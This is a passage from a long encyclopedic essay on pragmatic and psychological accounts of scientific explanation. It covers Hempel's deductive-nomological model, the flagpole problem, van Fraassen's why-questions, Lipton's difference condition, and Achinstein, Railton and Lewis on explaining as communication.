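# Pragmatic and psychological accounts of scientific explanation, and whether explanations must be true

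## What an explanation is, and the three questions in dispute

A scientific explanation answers the question of why something happened, or why things of a certain kind regularly happen. The impact of a large asteroid explains the extinction of the dinosaurs. General relativity explains why the point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun gradually moves forward. Plenty of accurate science explains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide to birds, whose descriptions may all be correct without explaining why a species looks or behaves as it does.

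Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers of science have tried to say what the field guide lacks. In *The nature and norms of scientific explanation*, Peña and Wright (2023) distinguish the debate about what explanations are from the debate about what makes one better than another. In both debates, philosophers disagree about the role of the audience. Some hold that whether an account explains, or explains well, depends partly on who is asking, what they want to know and what they can follow. Others hold that the facts settle the matter and that the audience only affects how the explanation is presented. Philosophers also disagree about whether explanations must be true, because scientists routinely explain things with models they know to be partly false.

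### Explanandum and explanans

The standard vocabulary comes from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim 1948). Its opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises quickly. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury has more room. Then the mercury warms too, and it rises because it expands much more than glass does.

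The drop and rise are the *explanandum*, the thing that needs explaining. The *explanans* is whatever explains it, here some particular conditions (the tube is glass, it holds mercury, the water is hot) and some general laws (how mercury and glass expand, how poorly glass conducts heat). Strictly, Hempel and Oppenheim used both words for sentences, so their explanandum was a description of the mercury's movement, not the movement itself. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, used "explanandum" for either one, which is more convenient and rarely causes confusion.

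### A fact, a text and an act

The word "explanation" causes more trouble. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, imagines a neuroscience teacher called Jon, whose subject is the action potential, the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. All of these are normal things to say:

- The flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane explains the action potential.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the membrane's voltage, explains the action potential.
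- Jon explains the action potential to his class.

The ions are a fact in the world, the equations are a text or model, and Jon's lecture is an act of telling someone. Craver counts a fourth use, for the representation in Jon's head, though he admits that "understanding" is the more natural word for it. He tests for ambiguity by joining the subjects in one sentence. "Jon and the ions explain the action potential" is nonsense, because the ions produce it while Jon lectures about it.

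A lecture can be wrong or hard to follow. Jon might wrongly teach that black holes inside the cell produce the pulse, and his students might learn this perfectly and repeat it in the exam. Or he might give an accurate lecture that none of them understand. The flow of ions is an event, so it is neither correct nor incorrect.

Craver holds the *ontic conception* of explanation, as did Wesley Salmon, whose causal theories did most to displace Hempel's. On this view, explanations are things in the world, such as causes and mechanisms, and a lecture or a model counts as explanatory because it describes them. One point in its favour is that people talk about explanations nobody will ever find. On the rival *epistemic conception*, explanations are representations of the world, so a world without anyone to represent it would contain causes but no explanations.

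This bears on the dispute about truth, because facts cannot be true or false. Peña and Wright point out that much work on idealized models assumes without argument that the models are the explanations. A defender of the ontic conception will reject that assumption and ask instead whether a model must be true to convey an explanation, which is largely the same problem.

### The deductive-nomological model

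Hempel and Oppenheim proposed that an explanation is an argument. Its premises are statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, together with general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, and its conclusion is the explanandum, E. A sound explanation has to meet four conditions:

1. E follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the derivation needs them.
3. The explanans has empirical content, so that someone could in principle test it by experiment or observation.
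4. The sentences of the explanans are true.

This is the *deductive-nomological model*, or DN model ("nomological" means, roughly, "having to do with laws"). None of its four conditions involves an audience. For the fourth, they required truth rather than strong support from the evidence, so that a refuted account never was a correct explanation, even if the evidence once supported it. They also held that explanation and prediction share one structure. For example, the thermometer argument would predict the drop if it were made before the thermometer went into the water.

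The best-known trouble for the model concerns a flagpole. Woodward, in *Explanation*, credits the case to Sylvain Bromberger. Take a pole 10 metres high, with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the shadow on level ground is

s = h / tan θ = 10 / tan 30° ≈ 17.3 metres.

That derivation meets all four conditions, and it does seem to explain the shadow. Now turn it round. From the shadow and the angle of the sun one can work out the height, h = s × tan θ = 10 metres. This is also a valid deduction. It needs the same law, anyone with a tape measure can test it, and every premise is true. Yet nobody thinks that the pole is 10 metres high *because* its shadow is 17.3 metres long. (The builder's order form might explain that.)

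Salmon added a case in which the premises are irrelevant to the outcome. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones is a man who takes them regularly, so he does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are not the reason Jones does not become pregnant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* reports that Hempel thought cases like the flagpole raise purely pragmatic issues. He held that some explanations that fit the model are useless to everyone, but that usefulness is not for philosophical analysis to decide. Bas van Fraassen later gave a very different pragmatic treatment of the flagpole. Most others accepted the case as a real objection to the model. Salmon gave the obvious diagnosis, that the pole causes the shadow and the shadow does not cause the pole. But Hempel could not simply require the explanans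 to cite the cause, because he and his allies thought causation itself needed analysis and hoped to analyze it in terms of laws. The flagpole seems to block that analysis, since the same laws connect pole and shadow in both directions.

### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's approach starts from experiments. On his view, an explanation tells people what the explanandum depends on, so that they can answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, summarizes this view as holding that causal information explains precisely because people can use it to answer such questions.

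Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, illustrate this with a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and the fertilizer X₂ that it gets:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where U covers unknown sources of error. Suppose a₁ is 2 centimetres per litre. Then three more litres over the season would have made the plant about 6 centimetres taller. This is nowhere near a law of nature. It may fail for other plants, and it fails for this one if someone pours on the whole season's water on the last day. It still explains the height, in a shallow way, because it correctly describes how the height would have differed over some range of changes. A theory of plant physiology that held over a wider range would explain it more deeply.

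The changes must be *interventions*. An intervention on the water is a change to it that affects the height only by way of the water. Watering with a high-pressure hose that batters the plant doesn't qualify, because the battering has its own effect on the height. The equation is explanatory only if it still holds under at least some interventions that would alter the height.

This handles the flagpole case fairly well. If we saw 3 metres off the pole, the shadow shrinks to about 12.1 metres, as the formula predicts. If we instead leave the pole and the sun alone and shorten the shadow by washing out its far end with a floodlight, the pole stays at its full height, and calculating that height from the shadow now gives the wrong answer. So the shadow shows *counterfactual dependence* on the pole, meaning that it would have been different had the pole been different, but the pole does not depend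 on the shadow in this way.

Hitchcock and Woodward drop Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement of laws. They keep the requirement of truth but loosen it, asking that the values an explanation assigns to its variables be "true (or approximately true)" of the system. Much of the later argument is about how inaccurate an explanation can be and still count as approximately true.

### Understanding, and the feeling of it

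People want explanations because they want to understand, and they often judge whether they have understood by how it feels. Hempel and Oppenheim were already suspicious of this feeling. They distinguished a sense of familiarity with a phenomenon from theoretical understanding, by which they meant seeing the phenomenon as a case of a general regularity. It is easy to have one without the other. Most people, for example, are more familiar with falling stones than with the law of gravitation that explains them.

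Their strongest example, which they took from Edgar Zilsel, concerns a town under long bombardment. People who are told that the town's morale collapsed find this easy to understand, but they would find it just as easy to understand if they were told that the population became defiant. Since people would have the same feeling of understanding in both cases, it can't be much evidence that either story is true.

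Real understanding is a grasp of what the phenomenon depends on, and a person shows it by what they can do. Craver suggests that Jon understands the action potential if he can say, for example, how the pulse would change if the ion concentrations or the distribution of channels in the membrane were different. Jon's students may feel entirely enlightened after the black-hole lecture, but Craver would say that they have only the illusion of understanding.

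Craver counts someone as understanding a phenomenon to the extent that they *correctly* grasp its causal structure. Anyone who starts from that definition assumes that understanding requires at least some truth, which some philosophers deny. It is safer to define understanding by the grasp and the abilities that go with it, and to argue separately about how much of the grasp has to be correct.

### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

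Every usable explanation leaves things out. This is called *abstraction*, and it does not make an explanation false. A physicist who explains how a box slides down a ramp without mentioning its colour has said nothing false about the colour. Craver's example of a very abstract account is a sketch of memory as encoding, storage and retrieval that omits how the brain does any of these. Such a sketch can be true even if it is shallow.

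*Idealization* is stating something false on purpose. The same physicist may assume that the ramp has no friction, and an electrophysiologist may treat a nerve fibre as a perfect cylinder, to get a simple description that fits a wide class of cases. The two practices can be hard to distinguish in conversation, where "ignore friction" could mean either one, but setting friction to zero in an equation is a false claim about friction.

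An *explanatory fiction* is an entity or process that doesn't exist but is supposed to help explain something. It goes further than an idealization, which misdescribes something real, such as the ramp. A possible example is the electron that circles the nucleus on a fixed path in Niels Bohr's early model of the atom.

*Factivism*, which many authors call veritism, is the view that an explanation, or the understanding it gives, requires truth. Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth condition is a strict version of this view. The condition is compatible with abstraction but not with idealization, because a derivation that has as a premise that a ramp is frictionless fails the condition as written.

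### Three questions

Philosophers disagree about whether explanation depends on the audience, whether it depends on understanding, and whether it must be true. Writers often conflate these questions by loosely contrasting "objective" and "pragmatic" views, but answering one does not settle the other two.

Take the audience. Vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for bats that have not. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, imagines two groups of researchers who both ask why the bats share food selectively when they might not share at all. One group wonders about natural selection and wants to hear that sharers do better because others later share with them. The other wonders how the trait passes down the generations, by genes or by learning. Potochnik argues that what explains the sharing for one group is no explanation for the other. Suppose she is right. It remains open whether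 the answer each group gets must be strictly true or may contain idealizations. Nor does it follow that anyone has to understand it, since an answer can address exactly what the researchers wanted to know and go over their heads. (Potochnik does think that explanations must be able to produce understanding, but she needs a further argument for that.)

If explaining requires that the audience understand, then Jon explained nothing in his faultless lecture, because his class was baffled. A milder requirement, that a suitably trained person *could* understand what he said, still links explanation to understanding, but his lecture meets it whoever is in the room. So one can accept that explanation is tied to understanding and still deny that it varies with the audience. Neither requirement settles whether the students who mastered the black-hole story understood anything, because that depends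 on whether understanding requires truth.

As for truth, suppose the box slides 5 metres from rest down a 30-degree ramp. It takes 1.43 seconds without friction and 1.49 seconds with a little friction (a coefficient of 0.05). Two philosophers might agree that the frictionless model explains why the box took about a second and a half, and so that an explanation may contain a falsehood, but disagree about what makes this falsehood acceptable. One says it depends on the questioner, because the error doesn't matter to someone timing the box with a wristwatch but does to someone using an electronic timer. The other says the falsehood is acceptable because gravity and the slope are responsible for nearly all of the result, whoever is asking. They can argue about this without settling whether anyone must understand the model for it to explain the result.

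## Explanations as answers to why-questions

If a wristwatch can make the frictionless ramp acceptable, then what explains what depends partly on the questioner. Bas van Fraassen developed the fullest theory of this kind in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can be used to ask different why-questions.

Van Fraassen wanted such a theory to defend *constructive empiricism*, his view that science aims at theories that fit whatever people can observe, and that scientists can accept a theory without believing what it implies about unobservable things such as atoms. Explanation seems to threaten this view, because if atomic theory's power to explain were evidence for its truth beyond its fit with observation, scientists would have grounds for believing in atoms. Van Fraassen replied that explanatory power is not extra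 evidence, because to explain something is just to use a theory's information to answer someone's question. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) describes explanation on this account as a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, whereas Hempel and his realist critics had written as if only the theory and the fact mattered.

### What the words leave open

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than hand it back to Eve. "He was hungry" is a good answer to the second question but not to the first. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the *contrast class*. Speakers rarely list it, because it is usually obvious to everyone in the conversation.

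People who ask the same why-question can also want different kinds of reason. If someone asks why blood circulates, one answer is that the heart pumps it, and another is that it circulates in order to carry oxygen to the tissues. Similarly, suppose a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son says that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb. This answer is impertinent if the father wants to know who is coming to visit, but it answers his question if the two of them are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit. The *relevance relation* is the kind of connection that the questioner is asking for.

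Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson in which a man dies in a road accident. The physician gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, the barrister as the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder as a defective brake, and the town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen thinks these answers cannot be combined, since the planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines different shrubbery, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. That seems too strong, because one person can believe both that better brakes would have prevented the crash and that lower shrubs would have. But he is right that nobody could pick out one of these factors as *the* cause just by studying the crash more closely.

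Van Fraassen has a more radical argument about counterfactuals, the "what if" claims on which Woodward's account rests. Suppose a fuse leads into a barrel of gunpowder. One observer says that if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Another, who knows how careful Tom is, says there would be none, because Tom would only light a fuse that he had disconnected first. Van Fraassen thinks the two claims don't contradict each other, since the first observer holds the fuse's connection fixed and the second holds Tom's caution fixed. He concludes that counterfactuals depend on context in a way that scientific statements do not, and so are not part of the scientific description of the world. Woodward's interventions partly answer this. The speakers still have to choose which change to consider, but once they agree on one that lights the fuse and leaves its connection alone, there is only one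 right answer, which depends on the physical facts about the gunpowder.

Van Fraassen also says that an omniscient being with no particular interests would have no explanations in our sense, because no why-question would ever arise for it. Defenders of the ontic conception would say that it had every explanation.

### When an answer is true

In the formal theory, a why-question Q is a triple,

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩,

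where P is the *topic* (the proposition that the questioner wants explained), X is the contrast class, which contains P and its alternatives, and R is the relevance relation. R holds between a possible reason A and the pair ⟨P, X⟩. A person who asks Q presupposes three things:

1. P is true.
2. Every other member of X is false.
3. At least one proposition that bears R to ⟨P, X⟩ is true.

A direct answer has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A". It is true exactly when P is true, the other members of X are false, and A is true. The sentence counts as an answer to Q only if A also bears R to ⟨P, X⟩. The word "because" indicates only this relevance. It does not imply a law of nature, or a causal claim unless R is a request for causes.

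Whether the question should be asked depends on the background knowledge K that the speakers share. A question *arises* if K implies the first two presuppositions and does not rule out the third. If someone asks for what purpose lightning struck the barn, and K implies that nobody intended it, then no proposition of the requested kind is true and the right response is to reject the question. Scientists do this fairly often. When Aristotelians asked why a body with no forces on it keeps moving, Galileo's followers replied, in effect, that this needed no explanation. Cani's example is the question of what causes gravity. Newton and his contemporaries regarded the lack of an answer as a gap in his theory, but as the theory's successes accumulated, physicists came to treat the question as illegitimate.

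Under these definitions, a "because" answer is true only if A is true, so nobody can truly explain a death by citing a haemorrhage that never happened. Yet van Fraassen denies that a theory must be true to explain. He says both that Newton explained the tides and that Newton's theory is incorrect. His basic notion is that one fact explains another *relative to a theory*, so the moon's pull explains the tides in Newton's theory, whether or not that theory is still accepted.

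This works for the tides, because the moon exists and does pull on the Earth, but Bohr's atom is a harder case. Van Fraassen says that Bohr's theory explained the hydrogen spectrum, but "because the electron dropped from one fixed orbit to another" is a false answer by his own definition, since electrons have no such orbits. He can say that a physicist in 1913 was immersed in the theory and spoke its language, and could give the answer while believing only that the theory fitted the observations. A physicist today could still say that the spectrum has an explanation in Bohr's theory, but she could not offer the orbits as her own answer. So van Fraassen requires the answer to be true, but not the theory behind it. When the answer mentions something we have reason to believe in only because of the theory, the theory can count as explanatory even though the answer is false.

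### How to rank answers

A true and relevant answer may still be a poor one. Van Fraassen proposes three tests of how good an answer is, but says he is less confident in them than in the rest of his theory.

The simplest is how probable A is, given the background K. An answer that K contradicts is out.

Speakers also judge how strongly A *favours* the topic over its alternatives. They cannot use all of K, because K already includes the fact that P happened and the alternatives did not. They use a selected part, K(Q), which contains general theory and some other facts but does not imply the topic. If K(Q) and A together imply P and rule out the rest of X, A favours the topic as strongly as possible. Otherwise the speakers compare the probabilities of P and its alternatives before and after adding A. Van Fraassen offers no formula, but says that the odds of P against its closest rivals should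 go up and the number of equally close rivals should go down.

An answer can therefore favour the topic while making it less probable. In his own illustration there are 1,000 possible outcomes. Ten of them, including the topic, start with a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 share what is left. After the answer, the topic has a probability of 0.090 and each of the other 999 has about 0.0009. The topic has lost a little probability, but it began level with nine rivals and now leads every alternative by about 99 to 1. (The number of rivals tied for second place actually rises, from nine to 999, so he must care more about the odds.)

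The remaining test compares A with other possible answers, which may be more probable, favour the topic more, or make A irrelevant. Suppose that a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admits both at about the same rate, because women tend to apply to the departments that reject most people. Janet applied to history and was rejected. Once we know which department she applied to, her sex makes no further difference to her chances. "Because she applied to history" therefore *screens off* "because she is a woman", and is the better answer.

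### Why Jones has paresis

Paresis is a severe disease that develops only from untreated syphilis, and few untreated patients get it. Doctors still cite syphilis to explain paresis. This made the disease a standard problem for Hempel, who wanted the explanans of a statistical explanation to make the explanandum highly probable.

Some invented numbers show how van Fraassen's tests apply to this case. Suppose that 1 man in 100 in Jones's town has untreated syphilis, and that a tenth of those men develop paresis. If we know nothing else about Jones or his neighbour, each has a 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 probability of developing paresis. The question is why Jones has it and his neighbour does not. The answer "Because Jones had untreated syphilis" raises Jones's probability to 0.1 and leaves his neighbour's at 0.001, so Jones is now 100 times as likely as his neighbour to develop paresis, rather than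 equally likely. If we add that the neighbour never had syphilis, the neighbour's probability falls to zero. That is a very good answer, even though Jones still had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the disease.

The question might instead be why Jones, rather than Brown, another untreated patient at the same clinic, has paresis. Everyone in the conversation already knows that both men had syphilis, so each starts with a 0.1 probability of paresis. Saying that Jones had untreated syphilis leaves both probabilities at 0.1. This true statement therefore doesn't explain why Jones rather than Brown has paresis, although it does explain why Jones rather than the neighbour has it.

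Cani argues that doctors should reject the question about Brown because medicine implies that it can have no answer. This seems too strong for paresis. Van Fraassen himself remarks that medicine is incomplete and may some day provide the answer, so "nobody knows yet" is a more accurate reply. Rejection better fits van Fraassen's parallel case of a uranium atom. Physics gives the probability that the atom decays in a given hour, and if the theory is complete, there is no further fact about why it decayed at that moment rather than a minute later.

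The verdict on Brown also depends on the choice of K(Q), which the theory does not explain. If K(Q) had left out the fact that both men had syphilis, the useless answer would have moved the odds from even to 100 to 1 and looked excellent. Van Fraassen concedes that he cannot say much about how people select K(Q), and adds that rival theorists can't either. The conversation makes the choice obvious in this case, but it won't always do so.

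### The tower and the shadow

The contrast class does not help with the flagpole problem, in which the same geometry lets us derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the reverse. Van Fraassen's solution is the relevance relation. He argued that if context determines which direction counts as explanatory, some context should reverse it, and he wrote a short story to provide one.

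The narrator is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower creeps towards them. He asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier says that he built it in 1930 to mark the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette. He made it 175 feet high, one foot for every year of the age she would have reached, and the sun and trigonometry did the rest. That night a housemaid gives another account. The Chevalier killed a maid whom he had loved to the point of madness, and the tower marks the place. He had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love at every sunset, and that is why the tower had to be so high. (She then leaves through the wall, which suggests how she came by her information.)

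In the housemaid's context, the length of the shadow is supposed to explain the height of the tower. But the Chevalier's *wish* for a shadow of that length determined the height, and that wish came before both the tower and the shadow. If someone had planted trees that cut the shadow short, the tower would have been just as high. Van Fraassen more or less grants this, since he says that the relevant factor in the housemaid's account is a person's desire. But then the wish explains the tower and the tower explains the shadow, both as ordinary causes, and the shadow does not explain the tower.

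Reversing an explanation in this way also requires someone with a purpose. Light from distant galaxies is shifted towards the red because the galaxies are receding, and nobody thinks that they recede because their light is red. No one arranged the galaxies to get the colour, so it is hard to see what story could reverse that explanation. Van Fraassen claimed only that such asymmetries are *sometimes* reversible. In the other cases, he says, the questioner wants to know how something came about, and the red shift did not bring about the recession. But that fact about the red shift does not depend on the questioner's interests.

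### Can anything explain anything?

In 1987, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that the theory lets in far too much. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, quote the main steps of the argument in order to reply to it. It exploits the fact that the formal definition puts no restrictions on R. Here is a version with an absurd answer:

1. Take any two true propositions. Let P be that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, and let A be that Paris is the capital of France.
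2. Let the contrast class X contain P and the false propositions that he died on some other day of that year.
3. Let R be a relation that A bears to ⟨P, X⟩ and that no other proposition bears to it.
4. All three presuppositions now hold. P is true, its alternatives are false, and there is a true proposition that bears R to the topic and contrast class.
5. "Kennedy died on 22 November, in contrast to the other days, because Paris is the capital of France" is therefore a true direct answer, and it is the only one.

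This works for any pair of truths. The tests for ranking answers do little to prevent it, because A is certainly true and has no rivals. A would also favour the topic if K(Q) included the statement "either Paris is not the capital of France, or Kennedy died on 22 November and no other day". That statement is true and does not on its own imply when Kennedy died, so van Fraassen's one explicit restriction on K(Q) does not exclude it.

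Kitcher and Salmon also gave a less artificial case, in which R is astral influence and the answer describes the positions of the stars and planets. The description may be accurate, and astrological theory may even yield the date, but they thought anyone who knows twentieth-century science should reject the question. They argued that van Fraassen could avoid the absurd results only by restricting R. He would then have to admit that theories have an objective virtue besides fitting the phenomena, which he set out to deny.

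Lloyd and Anderson, who credit the point to Alan Richardson, reply that van Fraassen had restricted R all along. They cite his remark that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". On their reading, accepted science determines which kinds of factor can be relevant, and the questioner's interests select among them. Astral influence is not one of those kinds, so van Fraassen would reject the astrological question as firmly as his critics do and would have no need to grade answers to it.

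Van Fraassen makes the remark while discussing causation, several pages before he presents the formal theory, and no clause of that theory corresponds to it. So the triviality argument succeeds against the definitions as he wrote them, but not against the book as a whole.

The repair concedes an objective element, at least for the audience. A person cannot get an astrological explanation just by wanting one. Lloyd and Anderson illustrate this with three people looking at a study of smoking and lung cancer. Bill asks what in the smoking histories explains why only one subject in a certain group developed cancer, and Jane answers that this subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick believes that smoking is irrelevant. If he believes this because his tarot reader told him so, he has no right to reject Bill's question and can say at most that he doesn't know the answer. He may reject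 it only if he justifiably holds a scientific theory on which smoking makes no difference.

But "objective" here means "listed by the science that people accept", and accepted science can be wrong. Lloyd and Anderson say that someone whose science gave no grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the astrological question. Salmon wanted more than this, and hoped to add Peter Railton's *ideal explanatory text*, a complete account of everything relevant to an event. Any actual explanation conveys part of that text. Lloyd and Anderson reply that people can consult such a text only through current science, so adding it would not change which questions scientists accept or how they judge the answers.

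That seems right about scientific practice, but it doesn't show that accepted science alone determines which factors are explanatory. When scientists drop a factor from their list, they normally say that they were mistaken to think it explained anything, not that it explained things until they changed their minds. The ideal text makes sense of this way of talking, while van Fraassen has to interpret it as speaking from within the newer theory. Choosing between these readings means deciding how much of a theory to believe, and Lloyd and Anderson are probably right that no study of how people explain things will settle that.

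### Lipton's difference condition

Peter Lipton kept the idea of contrast but required the relevance relation, which van Fraassen had left open, to be causal. Under his *difference condition*, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must name something that caused P, and nothing corresponding to that cause may appear among the events that led up to Q's not happening.

The condition gives the same verdicts on paresis without using probabilities. Jones's untreated syphilis is a cause of his paresis, and the healthy neighbour's history contains nothing corresponding to it, so the syphilis explains why Jones rather than the neighbour fell ill. It does not explain why Jones rather than Brown fell ill, because Brown's history does contain something corresponding. The condition also excludes the cases that were a problem for van Fraassen's account, because it requires a cause. Paris's being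 the capital of France did not cause Kennedy's death, neither did the planets, whatever theory of the planets people accept, and the tower's shadow did not cause the tower's height.

Lipton's account also shows that explaining why P rather than Q takes more than explaining P and noting that P prevented Q. Jones's paresis, for example, did not prevent his neighbour from having it too. The explainer only needs to find one cause that the two men's histories do not share, not a full account of why Jones fell ill when most men with syphilis do not. This makes contrastive explanations relatively easy to give and to follow, which is part of their appeal to researchers who explain the decisions of AI systems.

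Much depends on what "corresponding" means. One could object that Brown differs from Jones because he never had *Jones's* infection, only his own. The natural reply is that Brown's infection corresponds to Jones's because it could have led to paresis in the same way. That is a fact about the disease, which the person asking cannot change. If only infections of more than ten years led to paresis, and Brown's had lasted for three, the two would not correspond, and the length of Jones's infection would explain why he and not Brown had paresis.

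On this account, the questioner chooses the comparison and the causal facts determine the answer. Someone who thinks the facts settle what explains what can accept this. They need only add that "Why does Jones have paresis?" is short for several questions, each with its own correct answer.

Lipton's strictness means that his account covers fewer explanations, because some scientific explanations do not seem to cite causes. Van Fraassen's examples include the Pauli exclusion principle, which limits the states that the electrons in an atom can occupy at the same time and does not describe a process that leads from one event to another. Salmon raised a different objection, that not every explanation needs a contrast. He held that an explanation of an improbable event can acknowledge how improbable the event was. On his view, physics might explain the uranium atom's decay without giving any reason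 why it happened at that moment and not a minute later. Van Fraassen would agree that physics explains why an atom of this kind decayed, but he would insist that this answers a different question.

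## Explaining as an act of communication

Van Fraassen analyses explanation as a relation between a question and an answer, both of which could exist without anyone speaking. Other philosophers started from the ordinary event in which one person explains something to another. Such an event normally has an audience, which may affect whether anything gets explained or only what the speaker chooses to mention.

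### Questions a person cannot yet answer

In the early 1960s, Sylvain Bromberger asked what state a person has to be in to need an explanation. (Salmon, in his history of the field, lists him among those who broadly accepted Hempel's standard view and tried to improve it.) Ignorance alone isn't enough, since someone can be ignorant of a mountain's height without being puzzled by anything about the mountain.

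Now suppose she puts Hempel and Oppenheim's thermometer into hot water and sees the mercury drop. She thinks there is a right answer to the question of why it dropped, but every answer she can think of conflicts with something she believes, above all that mercury expands when heated. Bromberger called this situation a *p-predicament*. He also described a *b-predicament*, in which the person cannot conceive of the right answer. Someone with no concept of a germ is in this position if she asks why a wound festers.

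On Bromberger's account, explaining something to a person means, roughly, giving her what she needs to get out of her predicament. It may be enough to tell the woman with the thermometer that the glass heats up first. A glassblower might never have been puzzled, because he would have thought of the glass at once. So whether someone needs an explanation depends on what they already believe, but the right answer is the same for the woman and the glassblower.

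### Achinstein's definition

Peter Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), treated explaining as an *illocutionary act*, J. L. Austin's term for something a person does in saying something, such as promising or warning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the main condition of his definition. Under this condition, a speaker's words explain why a car crashed, for example, only if the speaker utters them intending to make it understandable why the car crashed. The speaker must also intend to do this by producing the knowledge, of the proposition the words express, that it correctly answers the question "Why did the car crash?"

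Each clause excludes something:

- *S utters u intending ...* The speaker needs a purpose but doesn't have to achieve it. Jon, the neuroscience teacher whose faultless lecture baffled his class, did explain the action potential. Someone who reads the same lecture aloud to test a microphone does not.
- *... to make q understandable ...* A person can state a cause for other reasons. A neighbour who shouts "He was drunk!" just to get the driver arrested is accusing him, not explaining the crash.
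- *... by producing the knowledge ...* If Jon says "Read chapter three", he may well intend his students to end up understanding the action potential. But he doesn't intend them to get there by knowing that "Read chapter three" is the answer, so he hasn't explained it.
- *... that it correctly answers Q.* Nobody can know a falsehood. A liar therefore can't have the required intention, but someone who is sincerely mistaken can. If Jon believes his story about black holes in the cell, he explains the action potential when he tells it, and his explanation is incorrect.

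Achinstein allows Q to be a who-, what-, when- or where-question as well as a why-question. The encyclopedia objects that this makes it hard to find any interesting property that all explanatory acts share. He does require the answer to be *content-giving*, which excludes "Mr. Pheeper died because Mr. Pheeper ceased to live". It also excludes the statement that light travels at 186,000 miles per second, because the number is too large to mean anything by itself. The encyclopedia suggests saying instead that light could circle the Earth about seven and a half times in a second. It finds the requirement vague, and whether an answer meets it does seem to depend on the listener, since an astronomer may be comfortable with the figure in miles per second.

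The definition separates whether an explanation is correct from whether it suits its audience. A householder who asks why the lights went out implicitly gives what Achinstein calls *instructions*, here that the answer should help her get the power back on. An answer that derives the absence of current from Maxwell's equations could be correct without following her instructions. The same answer might suit a physics student, who would give different instructions, but whether it is correct depends on the wiring in both cases.

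### The whole story and the part told

If correctness doesn't depend on the audience, the *selection view* may describe the audience's role more simply. It holds that the facts determine one complete explanation, and the audience only affects which part of it a speaker passes on.

Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, develops the *ideal explanatory text* that Salmon hoped to add to van Fraassen's theory. For an event with causes, this text would describe every link in the causal network that led to the event, the mechanisms involved, and the laws that govern them. It would also derive those laws from deeper theory and cover every level of analysis. The text would be infinite if time had no beginning or is infinitely divisible, but Railton replies that scientists aim only to be able to produce any part of it, and that they divide up the work. For example, a cosmologist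 may care how a chemist's reagents came into being even if the chemist doesn't.

A statement carries *explanatory information* to the extent that it would help someone who doesn't know the ideal text to answer questions about it correctly. Explanatoriness is therefore a matter of degree. Railton puts the remark that a muon decayed because it was unstable near the bottom of the scale, although even this implies that no other particle broke it apart. The statement that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock beside it contains uranium is more informative. His account of a milkweed plant that survives a herbicide ranks higher still. The spray cut the plant's probability of living another 24 hours from 0.9999 to 0.05, and by chance it lived. The derivations in physics textbooks are near the top.

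For Railton, a statement can carry explanatory information whether or not anyone recognizes it. Pragmatics concerns only what people in a given context take to be informative and how much they need to hear. He admits that he has no proper theory of explanatory information. By his definition, even the statement "the ideal text is more than a hundred words long" is slightly explanatory. He accepts this result and places the statement at the very bottom of the scale.

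David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". His account needs neither texts nor laws. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the approaching car, as well as the causes of each of these, and so on back. It also includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. If one person says that the tyre was the cause and another says it was the drink, Lewis thinks they may agree completely about the history and differ only about which part of it matters for some inquiry.

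He likewise treats a contrast as a way to indicate which part of an event's history the questioner wants. If asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, he could answer that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains would be the wrong answer, because it would also have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford.

On Lewis's account, explanatory information doesn't have to name a cause. This lets him accommodate the Pauli exclusion principle, which was a problem for Lipton's requirement that explanations cite causes. A collapsing star stops because any further collapse would violate the principle, and no counter-pressure halts it. This is negative information about the causal history of the stopping, since it tells us that the stopping had no causes except those of the collapse itself. Lewis even finds a little information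 in the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". It rules out the possibility that opium is inert and that the merchants secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. These replies are ingenious, but they make his thesis very hard to refute, because almost any true statement about why an event occurred will exclude *some* story about its causes.

Lewis lists several ways in which an act of explaining can go wrong. The information may be false or scanty, or the speaker may have guessed it. The listener may know it already, or want a different part of the history. The speaker may present it in a jumble, or so unconvincingly that nobody believes it, or may leave an old mistake uncorrected. Someone describing Melbourne's rail and tram network can fail in all the same ways, so Lewis concludes that "there is no special subject: pragmatics of explanation".

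### One crash, three reports

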